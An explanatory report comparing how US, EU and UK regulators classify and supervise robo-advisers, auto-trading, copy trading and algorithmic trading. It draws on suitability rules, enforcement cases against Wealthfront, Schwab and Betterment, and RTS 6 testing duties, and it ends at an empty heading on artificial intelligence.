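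The SEC responded by adopting Rule 3a-4, a safe harbour for discretionary services with many clients who each have relatively little to invest. A service that meets the rule's conditions does not have to register as an investment company (SEC, *Status of Investment Advisory Programs Under the Investment Company Act of 1940*, 1997). A service that misses a condition loses that certainty, but does not automatically count as an investment company. The SEC staff's 2017 guidance covered robo-advisers' reliance on the rule, among other subjects, according to *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (Anderson, Burns and colleagues, 2017).

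The eCFR's *Status of investment advisory programs*, the official online text of the rule, sets conditions about individual treatment, contact and ownership. The service must manage each account according to the client's finances and objectives. It must ask about these when the client opens the account, contact the client at least once a year to check for changes, and send a written reminder at least every quarter. Staff who know the account must be reasonably available to talk to the client. The client must also receive a quarterly statement of all trades, fees, deposits and withdrawals.

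The client may also impose reasonable restrictions. The saver may forbid the program to buy a particular bond fund, or require it to sell that fund if the account already holds it, but the rule does not entitle the saver to require a purchase. The client also keeps the rights of a direct owner, including the right to withdraw the securities, vote them and take legal action against their issuer without involving the service's other clients.

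A program may make the same trade in many accounts under this rule, since two people with the same finances and aims can reasonably hold the same portfolio. But a robo-adviser that asks for little more than age, income and goals may struggle to show that it treats clients individually. The rule also requires knowledgeable staff, so a fully automated service still needs people who can explain what it has done.

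### Newsletters that traded for their readers

Before robo-advisers, some publishers of investment newsletters offered a simpler form of automatic execution. Investment Executive's *SEC issues auto-trading alert* describes an arrangement in which the subscriber signed an agreement with a broker that allowed the publisher to direct trades in the subscriber's account. The publisher then e-mailed or faxed instructions to the broker, and the subscriber found out about the trades after the broker had executed them. Publishers usually charged a fee for this on top of the subscription.

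The SEC warned in an investor publication that letting someone else trade in an investor's account without asking the investor's permission first can be highly risky. It generally considers a firm that publishes a newsletter and also engages in auto-trading to be an investment adviser. The agency also charged Terry's Tips Inc., a Vermont company, and Terry Allen with violations in their auto-trading operation.

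The SEC's view is consistent with *Lowe*. Unlike the newsletters that the Supreme Court protected, auto-trading instructions were timed to market events and led to trades in particular people's accounts. When a newsletter tells all its readers to sell a share fund, each reader decides whether to do so. If the publisher sends the same words to a reader's broker, with authority to have them carried out, the publisher makes that decision.

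Firms still offer auto-trading, including some that have not registered. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* warns that the unregistered firms' advertisements often refer to consistent returns and the use of AI to inform trades. Some of these firms falsely claim partnerships with reputable brokers and use the brokers' logos without permission.

### The European test

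EU law has no separate category for auto-trading. Portfolio management is an investment service that requires authorisation. MiFID II defines it as managing portfolios that contain financial instruments, under client mandates and "on a discretionary client-by-client basis".

ESMA's *MiFID Questions and Answers* (2012) applied an almost identical definition from the earlier directive to a website that resembled the American newsletters. Clients chose one or more third-party providers of trade signals and authorised the website's operator to issue orders on their behalf. The operator turned every signal into an order without further action by the client. ESMA concluded that the operator was exercising discretion and therefore providing portfolio management, even though someone else had produced the signals. As a portfolio manager, the operator had to assess suitability and send clients regular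 reports.

In ESMA's view, such a website would be managing portfolios even if clients could set the amount they wanted to invest or were prepared to lose. It would not be managing portfolios if the client had to confirm each signal before the operator sent an order, or if the client set the detailed parameters for each transaction, such as buying instrument A when its price on market B reached a given level. Unlike a loss limit, such parameters leave the firm nothing to decide.

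Eleven years later, ESMA applied the same reasoning to copy trading, in which a client's account follows the trades of another investor. According to ESMA's *Supervisory expectations in relation to firms offering copy trading services* (2023), a client can give the mandate by clicking a button marked "autocopy" or "auto-follow". That click authorises a series of later trades, in amounts and instruments the client has not yet seen.

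ESMA considered a service that gives the client a limited time to approve, change or cancel a trade before the firm executes it. This is still portfolio management, because the trade goes ahead if the client does nothing. The same is likely true if clients can set stop-losses (instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level), limit their borrowing or close positions. Approving trades in bulk beforehand does not count as acting on each one, and ESMA compared it to "a blank check".

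When the client has to act on each signal, the firm passes on or executes the client's orders, and it may also be giving investment advice if its signals are personal recommendations. If a client sees a trade on social media and independently enters the same order with a broker, the broker is probably only executing it. ESMA noted that the person who posted the trade may still be giving investment advice.

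When two firms share the work, ESMA assesses each one separately. A firm that collects signals and automatically sends the resulting orders to a broker is managing portfolios, and the broker is executing orders. But a firm that runs the whole service and has a direct link to the traders its clients copy is very unlikely to be only executing orders.

The managing firm cannot pass its responsibility to the copied trader, who chooses the instruments but does not know the results of the followers' suitability assessments. ESMA suggested that supervisors ask whether the mandate covers instrument types and risks such as concentration, and whether the firm can show that copied trades stay within the mandate.

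The type of service also changes what clients learn about costs. For portfolio management, the firm gives an estimate before the service starts and does not have to disclose costs before each trade. When it advises on each copied trade, it must include the costs of that trade in the advice. A client who switches on automatic copying therefore gets more protection for the account as a whole but less information before each trade.

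ESMA's test is less flexible than the American one but easier to apply, since a supervisor can check whether a trade goes ahead without the client. Under the SEC's list, a broker may choose a bond that matches a customer's specified rating and maturity without becoming an adviser. On ESMA's reasoning, an EU firm that did this automatically would probably be managing a portfolio, since the client had neither chosen the bond nor confirmed the purchase. One weakness of the EU test is that it depends on whether the client must confirm the trade, however little thought the client gives to it.

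### Crypto-assets and the United Kingdom

In April 2025, ESMA (2025) extended this approach to copy trading in crypto-assets, which fall under a separate EU regulation, MiCA. The two regimes define advice and portfolio management similarly, and ESMA considered that firms should interpret the definitions consistently. The answer extends only the guidance on classifying the service, so it does not apply the 2023 expectations on matters such as costs and the pay of copied traders to crypto firms.

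Managing someone else's investments with discretion is a regulated activity in the UK, so a firm needs the FCA's permission to do it as a business. ESMA issued its 2012 answer while the UK was an EU member, and the reasoning fits the British concept well, so automatic copying that needs no action from the client is likely to count as managing investments. ESMA published its 2023 briefing after Brexit, so its treatment of objection periods and bulk approval does not bind the FCA.

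### The $20,000 account

The table shows how these tests apply to the saver's account if a firm offers the program and presents the proposed sale and purchase as suitable for the saver.

| Setting | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program shows the idea and the saver enters both orders | Recommendation by a broker, or advice by an adviser without discretion | Investment advice | Regulated advice, or targeted support if the firm has permission |
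| Program prepares both orders and the saver approves each | As above, plus brokerage | Investment advice, plus passing on or executing orders | As above, plus handling the orders |
| Saver sets the fund, quantity and price that trigger each order | Customer's own order, with no discretion | Passing on or executing orders | Probably as in the EU |
| Program trades unless the saver objects within an hour | Probably discretion | Portfolio management | Probably managing investments |
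| Program trades by itself | Unlimited discretion, so the firm is an adviser | Portfolio management | Managing investments |

In the third row, the firm may also have given advice if it suggested the trigger. In the fourth, a US broker would be unwise to argue that it consulted the saver by sending a notice, because FINRA accepts a customer's silence as consent only in a narrow case involving money market funds, and only after 30 days rather than an hour.

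Approving each order can still leave details undecided. Suppose the saver approves both orders, but the shares sell at $98 and the proceeds cover only 156 of the 160 bond units. If the program buys 156, it has changed the quantity, which goes beyond choosing a time and price. A cautious US broker would ask again, or ask at the start for approval to spend the proceeds on the bond fund, although Rule 3260 does not make clear whether that is a "definite amount". ESMA requires client action before each transaction, which also suggests that the program needs a new approval or an instruction that covers the shortfall.

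Rebalancing is harder to classify. If the share fund rises from $100 to $120 after the original trade, a program that keeps a 60/40 mix would sell 8 share units for $960 and put the money into bonds.

If the saver chose the two funds, the 60/40 target and the exact point at which the program must restore it, the sale follows from the saver's instructions. This resembles ESMA's example of a client who sets every trigger and the SEC's example of trading within specific parameters. If the program chose the target and can change it, the firm has discretion in all three jurisdictions. Many services would fall between these cases because the program proposes the mix and the saver accepts it, along with all future rebalancing, in a single click. ESMA's rejection of bulk approval suggests that this is portfolio management in the EU. In the United States, the firm could argue that its discretion is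 limited, but that argument would be weaker if the firm monitored the account continuously.

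## Suitability: what must be known before recommending or acting

Under the suitability requirement, a firm that recommends trades or makes them for a client must know enough about the client to judge whether the trades suit them.

Suppose the saver with $20,000 in a share fund needs $15,000 of it for a house deposit next year. If shares fell by 40% before then, the account would be worth $12,000. If the saver had first moved $8,000 into bonds, and the bonds had held their value, the account would be worth $15,200 after the same fall. The program's proposal looks much better once the firm knows about the deposit, but not every firm has to ask about such plans.

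### Four levels of checking in the EU and UK

MiFID II sorts investment services into levels. The more a firm influences or makes a client's decisions, the more it has to find out about that client. The UK kept this system after Brexit.

| Level | What the firm must know | If the client withholds it | If the product does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution-only | Nothing about the client's experience, finances or aims | The order goes ahead | The firm does not check |
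| Appropriateness | Knowledge and experience of that type of product | The firm warns that it cannot judge, and may then proceed | The firm warns the client, and may then proceed |
| Suitability | Also finances, including the ability to bear losses, and aims, including tolerance for risk | The firm may not advise or manage | The firm may not recommend or buy it |
| Periodic suitability, for managed accounts | The same facts, kept up to date | The firm follows a procedure it must set in advance | The firm changes the holdings or agrees a new mandate |

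A firm can offer an execution-only service only if the client initiates the trade, the product is simple, and the firm warns the client that it is not checking whether the product fits. Listed shares, ordinary bonds and most funds that follow the EU's rules for retail funds count as simple. Options and other complex products require at least an appropriateness assessment, even when the client chose them alone. ESMA published separate guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only services in January 2022, according to PwC Legal's *ESMA publishes final guidelines on appropriateness and execution-only requirements under MiFID II*.

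A client's refusal to answer questions matters more when a firm must assess suitability. Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances. A saver who will not discuss a house deposit may therefore lose access to advice, but can still buy the same fund on an execution-only basis. The guidelines are subject to the "comply or explain" procedure, and the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes translations for Guidelines on MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) confirms that the Irish authority complies and that they apply from 3 October 2023.

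ESMA allows the amount of information a firm needs to vary with the service, but the standard of client protection must stay the same. A client who wants advice on a small part of their savings can provide less detail than one who wants advice on all of them. If the firm is considering an investment that is hard to sell, it must also find out how long the client is prepared to hold it.

Clients with managed accounts may need to understand less, because the firm makes the decisions. ESMA expects a client who receives advice to understand each product the firm recommends. A client with a managed portfolio should understand its overall risks and have a general grasp of the risks of each type of investment in it. The firm can then compare each trade with the strategy in the mandate. If the saver's mandate describes a portfolio of shares, the program may swap one share fund for another. Before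 moving the account into a bond strategy, the firm would have to discuss the change with the saver, review suitability and agree a new mandate.

ESMA adds a test for switches, in which the client sells one investment to buy another. The firm must be able to show that the expected benefits exceed the costs. The program's proposal is a switch, and protecting the deposit could justify the cost of switching. A firm cannot escape the test by advising a sale now and the related purchase a few days later. If a committee makes the same switch for many similar accounts, it may analyse the costs and benefits once for all, provided the firm has controls to identify clients who need separate treatment.

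### Three American duties

American duties depend on the kind of firm and the kind of customer. The oldest of the current rules for brokers is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, which has three parts:

- Reasonable-basis suitability: the broker must understand the investment and have good reason to believe it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific suitability: the broker must have good reason to believe it suits this customer.
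- Quantitative suitability: a series of recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks suitable.

A program that trades too much can violate the third part. If a broker's program recommended a sale and purchase every month, at $160 for the pair, a saver with a $20,000 account would pay $1,920 a year and have to earn 9.6% just to break even. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* (2012), this part applied only to brokers who controlled the customer's account. The current rule has no such condition, so a broker cannot answer a charge of excessive trading just by showing that the customer agreed to every trade.

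The rule lists what a broker should try to learn: the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. The house deposit affects at least the time horizon and the need for cash. A broker may leave out a factor only if it documents why the factor is irrelevant. A broker cannot disclaim its suitability duty, but if the customer withholds something, it may still make a recommendation as long as it has enough information to reasonably believe the recommendation is suitable.

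Since 30 June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. That regulation covers recommendations to people who invest for personal, family or household purposes, so it would govern a broker's advice to the saver. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to other customers, such as companies and institutions. Regulation Best Interest keeps the three parts of the older rule and also requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest, without putting its own interest first, and to take costs into account. The broker must also disclose important facts about the relationship, deal with conflicts of interest and maintain procedures for complying.

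An investment adviser's fiduciary duty includes suitability, which the SEC's staff apply to both the adviser's first recommendation and its continuing advice. An adviser that manages a saver's account must therefore consider whether the portfolio still fits after the saver decides to buy a house. A broker that recommended the portfolio once and did not agree to monitor it usually has no such duty.

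None of the three duties covers a trade that the customer chooses without a recommendation or advice. FINRA's suitability rule and the SEC's Regulation Best Interest apply only to recommended securities and strategies. An adviser's duty comes from the advisory relationship, and a customer who only places orders with a broker has no such relationship. The United States has no general equivalent of the appropriateness assessment. FINRA requires brokers to look into a customer's finances and experience before approving an account for options trading, but a customer can buy most other complex products without such a check.

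### What a program can learn about its client

Regulators did not create a separate suitability standard for software. FINRA said in 2016 that the same principles of customer profiling apply whether advice comes from a professional or an algorithm, as quoted in JD Supra's *FINRA Reports on Robo-Advisors*. These principles are harder to apply to software because a human adviser can notice hesitation, ask why the client wants the money and remember that the client mentioned a house, while a program usually has only the answers to its questionnaire.

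In February 2017 the SEC's staff asked robo-advisers to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information to support the advice, whether the questions are clear or come with explanations, and whether the firm deals with inconsistent answers, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update Addressing Advisers Act Obligations of Robo-Advisers*. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) points out that the staff said only that advisers "may wish to consider" these matters.

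ESMA gave more detailed guidance on how to question clients. A firm should test clients' knowledge with multiple-choice questions that have right answers rather than ask whether they understand a product, because people tend to overestimate their knowledge. ESMA considers this risk greater when clients deal with a program. The firm should also ask what loss a client would accept over a given period and what income and debts the client has, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk or has enough money to invest. A robo-adviser must also explain how far humans are involved and whether and how the client can reach one.

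FINRA recommended in 2016 that firms assess both a customer's willingness to take risk and their capacity to take it. A customer saving for a house may be willing to accept a 40% loss but unable to afford it. If a program combines willingness and capacity into one score, a high value for the first can hide a low value for the second.

Some of the relevant facts may concern other people. *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*, Hedge Fund Alpha's reprint of the opening of the 2016 report, gives the example of a married client whose spouse also has investment accounts. A program with data on only one account may sell investments at a loss to cut the couple's tax bill, and even if its calculations are correct for that account, it may harm the couple by producing losses they cannot use.

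ESMA expects firms to resolve conflicting answers, such as those from a client with little knowledge and an aggressive attitude to risk, or from a cautious client with ambitious goals. The questionnaire can alert the client to the conflict and suggest reviewing the answers, or the system can flag them for an employee to follow up. The first method is cheaper, but it shows the client which answers to change to get past the warning. For a similar reason, ESMA suggests that firms look out for clients who update their profile too often, or just before a recommended investment, in case someone has encouraged them to make an unsuitable product appear suitable.

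Many robo-advisers let a client choose a different portfolio from the one the program recommended, sometimes with no chance to discuss the choice with anyone. The SEC's staff suggested that the firm explain why it considers other portfolios more appropriate for the client's goals and risk profile, and perhaps use a pop-up to point out the mismatch. ESMA is stricter about who makes the assessment, and says a firm should not ask a client to confirm that an investment is suitable or give the impression that the client decides this.

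A firm must also check the program itself. The SEC's staff suggested testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, and checking that changes do not harm clients' accounts. ESMA wants firms to document the algorithm's design and decision rules, keep test results and records of every change, and employ staff who can understand and review the advice. A firm should be able to suspend the advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. It must also keep records that explain why it recommended or made a trade, even when the client did not follow the recommendation.

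Dechert objected to this scrutiny, arguing that automated advice might face a higher standard of liability simply because a program, unlike human judgement, leaves an audit trail that makes its mistakes easier to find. The concern is fair, but it leaves out FINRA's 2016 warning that one faulty algorithm can harm many investors at once.

### What the reviews found

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was early to examine how automated services worked in practice. Its 2018 review, *Automated investment services*, covered seven firms that managed portfolios online, which together made up over half of that market, and three that gave one-off automated advice.

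Many of the portfolio managers did not properly evaluate clients' knowledge, objectives or capacity for loss. Some did not ask about knowledge and experience because they believed their service suited everyone. Most could not show that they had up-to-date information about existing clients. The advice firms relied too much on assumptions, and some did not ask enough about debts and other outgoings to know whether a client should be investing at all.

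The FCA also found cases in which firms recommended one transaction and the client ended up with another. Clients could disregard the advice without any warning, so it was unclear whether the trade was advised or execution-only. British firms call a client who insists on acting against their advice an "insistent client", and they need a record that this happened. In other cases a human adviser stepped in without recording why. Either way, the firm would struggle to prove that its advice was suitable.

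The SEC published the results of its robo-adviser examinations in a November 2021 risk alert. The examinations covered how robo-advisers work and how they meet their fiduciary duties, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Almost every firm examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for the firm to correct. InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) highlighted the risk questionnaires as a major concern. Many firms were also not testing whether their algorithms' advice matched clients' objectives.

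Neither review measured how much money clients lost as a result. A deficiency letter does not prove that anyone received a bad portfolio, and examiners often find something to correct at traditional advisers too. Still, two regulators reported weak questionnaires three years apart, although both had already published guidance on the subject.

The FCA sent feedback letters, and many firms changed their processes as a result. In reply to an information request, the FCA (2019) confirmed that it took no enforcement action against any of the online portfolio managers between May 2018 and 3 January 2019. The SEC, by contrast, brought its first two robo-adviser cases in that period.

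### Three enforcement cases

The best-known American cases concern failures that a suitability questionnaire would not have prevented. In each case, the firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC (2018) found that Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, had told clients in its tax-loss harvesting service that it would monitor their accounts for wash sales but had not done so. In a wash sale, an investor sells at a loss and buys a substantially identical investment within thirty days, so the tax authority disallows the loss. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of enrolled accounts. The firm paid a $250,000 penalty.

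Wealthfront replied that wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses it had harvested for clients between 2014 and 2016, according to Financial Advisor's *SEC Charges First Robo-Advisors With Fraud*. Both figures can be right, since many accounts may each have had a few small wash sales. The SEC faulted Wealthfront's disclosure because the firm had promised a check that it did not perform. Hedgeable, the second firm charged that day, also had a disclosure problem. It advertised its performance using less than 4% of its client accounts, which had done better than average, and it paid $80,000.

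Schwab's case concerned the advice more directly. The preset cash holdings that the SEC later cited in its 2023 proposal went to an affiliated bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that the cash would cost clients money under most market conditions without reducing their risk. Schwab made misleading disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018. Three Schwab subsidiaries paid about $52 million in disgorgement (the return of improper gains) and interest, plus a $135 million penalty.

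The SEC charged Schwab with failing to disclose this, but the underlying fault was in the portfolios. A client could have answered every question honestly and still ended up with too much cash in their portfolio, because Schwab set the cash allocation partly by how much it wanted to earn. Better disclosure would have let clients leave but would not have improved the portfolios of those who stayed.

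The third case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), involved several faults in one service, a program that scanned clients' accounts for investments to sell at a loss for tax purposes. More than 25,000 accounts together lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

About $1.9 million of this came from Betterment's switch in January 2016 from scanning each account every trading day to scanning every other trading day, while it continued to advertise daily scanning until 2019. This was a disclosure failure, since the firm could choose how often to scan as long as it told clients. Another $1 million came from a limit on harvesting for clients who combined Betterment's portfolio with another manager's. The limit had a sensible purpose, to avoid wash sales between the two portfolios, but Betterment did not disclose the limit.

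The remaining $1.1 million came from failures of execution, in which two coding errors switched the service off for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. Betterment discovered one error only after a client inquired, and the other, which had lasted nearly three years, only after another investment adviser did. Such an error is hard for clients to notice, because an account shows no trades both when there are no losses to harvest and when the service is off. Betterment paid a $9 million penalty, which went into a fund for the clients affected.

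Betterment also had no accurate record of which clients had enabled the service between March 2016 and October 2017. The SEC treated a client's selections on the website as written agreements that the firm had to keep. The firm lacked an adequate procedure for making sure that engineers told compliance staff about code changes. Simple negligence is enough to violate the provision of the Investment Advisers Act that the SEC applied, so Betterment could be liable without having intended to mislead anyone.

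None of the three firms was charged with giving unsuitable advice. That is weak evidence that the advice was suitable, because the SEC's examiners had also found problems with the questionnaires. It is probably easier to show that an advertisement was false than to show that a portfolio was wrong for each of thousands of clients, whose finances may have been very different from their questionnaire answers.

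### Does a client who decides alone need less protection?

The rules give the least protection to a client who trades without advice. One justification is that such a client has not relied on anyone else's judgement. Another is that if brokers had to investigate the finances of everyone who wanted to buy a fund, trading would become slower and more expensive, and people who preferred to keep their finances private could not invest.

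These are good reasons to limit the broker's responsibility, but they do not show that the client needs less protection. The saver who keeps $20,000 in shares will be $3,000 short of the deposit after a 40% fall, whether a program or the saver made the decision. A person who trades alone may also know less than one who pays for advice, and may have chosen to trade alone because it was cheaper. ESMA itself expects clients to understand more when they make the final decision on a recommendation than when a firm manages their money, yet a client who buys a simple product without advice does not have to show any understanding.

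The EU and UK deal with part of this problem by requiring the appropriateness assessment for complex products. The assessment helps a client who does not understand an option, but not the saver, who may understand a share fund well. The fund is simple, but it is a poor choice because of when the saver needs the money. A warning is also weak protection if the client can click past it. Checking clients' finances before every self-directed trade would deal with both problems, but it would turn execution-only brokers into something close to advisers.

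The case for leaving these clients alone is therefore strongest when the firm has no part in the decision. It is much weaker when a client has just rejected a program's advice, as in the FCA's review, or has responded to a series of prompts from an app. When the customer's own AI agent places the order, it is less clear who made the decision, although the broker may see only an ordinary self-directed trade.

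## Algorithmic trading: when software sets the terms of an order

The rules on algorithmic trading apply when software sets any of an order's terms, whether or not anyone advised the client, so they can cover a trade that needs no suitability check.

### The definition in EU law

Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual terms of orders with "limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes systems used only to send orders to trading venues (exchanges and similar markets), confirm orders, process them without determining any of their terms, or handle trades after execution.

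In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA read this definition broadly. Trading is algorithmic if software determines even one parameter of the order, such as when to send it, while a trader chooses the fund, the quantity and the price. A trader's approval of each order does not change that, because trading falls outside the definition only if people determine every parameter.

ESMA worried that, without a shared definition, firms would under-report their algorithms and fail to test, document and control them. It saw a greater risk where firms buy software from suppliers, because the software may contain algorithms the firm has not recognised as such.

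A broad definition of algorithmic trading covers almost everyone. ESMA observed that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. The definition therefore does little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, and regulators have to do that afterwards by varying how much testing and documentation they expect from each firm.

### Cases near the line

A program that only proposes a trade to the saver is outside the definition of algorithmic trading. But ESMA includes trading signals and machine-learning models that influence an algorithm's decisions, even if they play no part in sending orders. A forecast that bonds will beat shares is therefore covered if it feeds a program that trades on it, but not if a trader just reads it on a screen.

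Execution algorithms count as algorithmic trading even when a person has made the investment decision. For example, if a fund manager decides to sell 8 million units, a program might spread the sale evenly over 400 minutes, at 20,000 units a minute. The manager chose the investment and the total, but the program determines the timing and size of each smaller order. Software that chooses between such methods, such as selling evenly over time or in proportion to the market's trading volume, also counts.

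Routers are harder to classify. Using a simple router, which passes a complete order to an exchange, is not algorithmic trading. Using a smart order router is algorithmic trading if the router determines anything besides the venue, for example by splitting an order for 80 units into one of 50 and one of 30. Moving the unsold part of an order between exchanges in response to live prices also counts. Under ESMA's test for smart routers, sending the whole order to the cheapest exchange seems not to count, because the router chooses only the venue. But ESMA also lists choosing a venue by cost, speed or execution quality as algorithmic trading when it goes "beyond simple routing", and does not explain where simple routing ends.

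A stop-loss order, such as the saver's instruction to sell 80 units if the price falls to $95, is also hard to classify. The saver has fixed the quantity and the trigger, which suggests that the software determines nothing. But the software detects when to sell, and ESMA's list of algorithmic activities includes adjusting trading in response to stop-loss triggers. The list seems to be aimed at firms that manage their own risk, so it probably doesn't cover a customer's single order, but ESMA gave no example of one.

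### Advice for the client, algorithmic trading for the market

The table classifies six arrangements in the EU by who decides for the client (the discretion test) and what sets the order's terms (the algorithmic trading test).

| Arrangement | Client protection | Algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Program proposes a trade and the saver enters the orders | Investment advice | No, unless the broker's execution is algorithmic |
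| Program fills in the orders and the saver approves them | Investment advice, plus passing on or executing orders | Yes |
| Program restores a 60/40 mix by rules the saver set in full | Probably passing on or executing the saver's orders | Yes |
| Manager picks trades and phones them to a broker | Portfolio management | Not on the manager's part |
| Saver picks a trade and the broker's program slices the order | Executing orders | Yes |
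| Saver picks a trade and a simple router sends it whole | Executing orders | No |

In the second row, a firm may be only an adviser for client protection purposes and still have an algorithmic trading system. In the third row, software without discretion is still subject to the market rules, because ESMA counts automated rebalancing by pre-defined rules as algorithmic trading. In the fourth row, by contrast, the manager has no algorithms but owes the client the full duties of portfolio management.

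If 100,000 savers each chose the same rebalancing rule, none of them could complain that a firm had decided for them, but the exchange would still receive all their sell orders on the same morning.

Adding an approval button can turn portfolio management into advice under the EU's discretion test, but it will not remove the duties that come with algorithmic trading. A firm that redesigns its product to fall outside one set of rules should therefore check the other separately.

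### Testing and a limited launch

Those duties are mainly in RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The UK kept RTS 6 after Brexit, so evidence from British firms helps show how it works in practice.

Before a firm uses a new algorithm, it must have a set method for developing and testing it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The method must ensure four things:

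- The algorithm does not behave in unintended ways.
- It complies with the firm's own obligations under RTS 6.
- It complies with the rules and systems of the venues where it will trade.
- It does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and allows the firm to switch it off if necessary.

The firm must test for most of this in an environment separate from its trading environment. It must also run conformance tests, which check that the algorithm and the venue's system exchange and process messages correctly. For the saver's program, a conformance test might show whether it correctly handles a message that only 50 of its 80 units have sold. A program that treated this message as a failure of the whole order might send the order again and sell too much.

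The European Commission exempted algorithms from most of the testing duties if they only made investment decisions and left people to execute them by hand. It reasoned that testing should reflect an algorithm's potential effect on the market. Under ESMA's broad definition, such an algorithm might still count as algorithmic trading if it set the quantity of an order, but a fault could reach an exchange only if a person entered the order.

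Passing the tests does not entitle an algorithm to trade freely. Article 8 of RTS 6, on controlled deployment, requires the firm to set limits in advance on:

- the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades;
- the price, value and number of its orders;
- its positions, meaning how much it may hold or owe;
- the number of venues to which it sends orders.

The European Commission explained that the firm should set these limits cautiously and monitor a newly launched algorithm more intensively, even if it has worked well on another venue. The limits apply in addition to the pre-trade controls that every order must pass for as long as the algorithm is in use.

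Suppose the firm behind the saver's program launches it for 500 accounts, limits it to two funds on one exchange, and caps its sales at $5 million a day. If a fault makes every account sell $8,000 of the share fund at once, the program sells $4 million. Without the launch limits, the same fault would affect 100,000 accounts instead of 500 and produce $800 million of orders.

Article 8 contains no figures, no minimum trial period and no test for when a firm may raise its limits. A firm could comply with the wording by setting limits too high to have any effect, although it would then have to explain to its supervisor why they were cautious.

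In practice, firms seem to go further than the wording requires. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The firms introduced algorithms gradually, in phases, using small pilot trades that staff scrutinised closely. Many also repeated the full review before using an algorithm in a new market, even if it had run for years in another. Some firms documented each stage and had senior staff approve it, but others had no formal deployment procedure and left it unclear who was responsible.

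The FCA wrote of "some firms" and "most firms" without giving numbers, and it did not measure whether phased launches had prevented any incidents. Firms that risk their own capital also have a strong reason to start small, while those that trade customers' money have less to lose directly and may be less cautious.

### Stress tests and the yearly self-assessment

RTS 6 requires a firm to test once a year whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume in that period. Messages include new orders, changes and cancellations. ESMA accepts that the trading volume test is harder, because it covers the whole process from creating an order to settling the records after the trade, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance that the system would cope.

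This test suits a firm whose business grows steadily, but it suits a pilot much less well. If a pilot has 500 accounts and its busiest day involved one sale and one purchase in each, the firm has seen 1,000 orders and must show that it can handle 2,000. Extending the program to all 100,000 accounts would produce 200,000 orders on a similar day, a hundred times more than the test covered. A careful firm would therefore test for the size it plans to reach. The doubling rule alone does not require this, but RTS 6 supports it through a general requirement that tests reflect the nature of the firm's trading.

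Besides capacity, the annual self-assessment covers the firm's algorithms and strategies, governance, business continuity plans, and overall compliance with the algorithmic trading rules. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. ESMA expects firms to assess their compliance with RTS 6 article by article and give a reason for each conclusion, which makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient article.

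According to the FCA, some of the British firms' self-assessments did not address parts of RTS 6 at all, such as outsourced technology or training for compliance staff. Overall, the assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. The FCA confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a request for information, that it had required two firms to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make progress.

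### Small changes that add up to a new algorithm

An algorithm that passed its tests in January may be very different by December. Firms must therefore test again after a material change, which ESMA defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting when they:

- change how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity;
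- change its order types, or how it slices or routes orders;
- use it for new instruments, venues or asset classes;
- change risk thresholds, alerts or the logic of the kill switch;
- replace a supplier or data feed, or change the trading system or the way the firm reaches the market;
- retrain or modify a machine-learning component.

Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must review each proposed material change to a firm's live trading systems, in more depth for bigger changes. The firm must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The SEC's case against Betterment, brought under different rules, shows why such records matter, because the firm had lost accurate records of which clients had enabled its tax service.

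ESMA was particularly concerned about changes too small to trigger a review. Firms regularly recalibrate their models, and a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change in output that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm's program manages 100,000 accounts of $20,000 each, $2 billion in total, and aims to hold 60% in shares. Every month the firm updates the model with new data, and the target for shares falls by half a percentage point. Each update leads to about $10 million of sales, which looks routine. After a year the target is 54%, the program has sold $120 million of shares, and clients hold a noticeably different portfolio from the one the firm tested.

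A firm will not notice gradual drift in an algorithm if it compares each version only with the one before. It would notice if it compared each version with the last fully tested one, and it could retest once the difference passed a set limit. ESMA told firms to manage the risk but did not prescribe a method or a limit, so each firm has to decide how much drift to allow.

Most of the firms in the FCA's review had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. These checks are sensible but might not reveal gradual drift, because an approver who sees one half-point change at a time may reasonably approve twelve in a row.

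### Artificial intelligence

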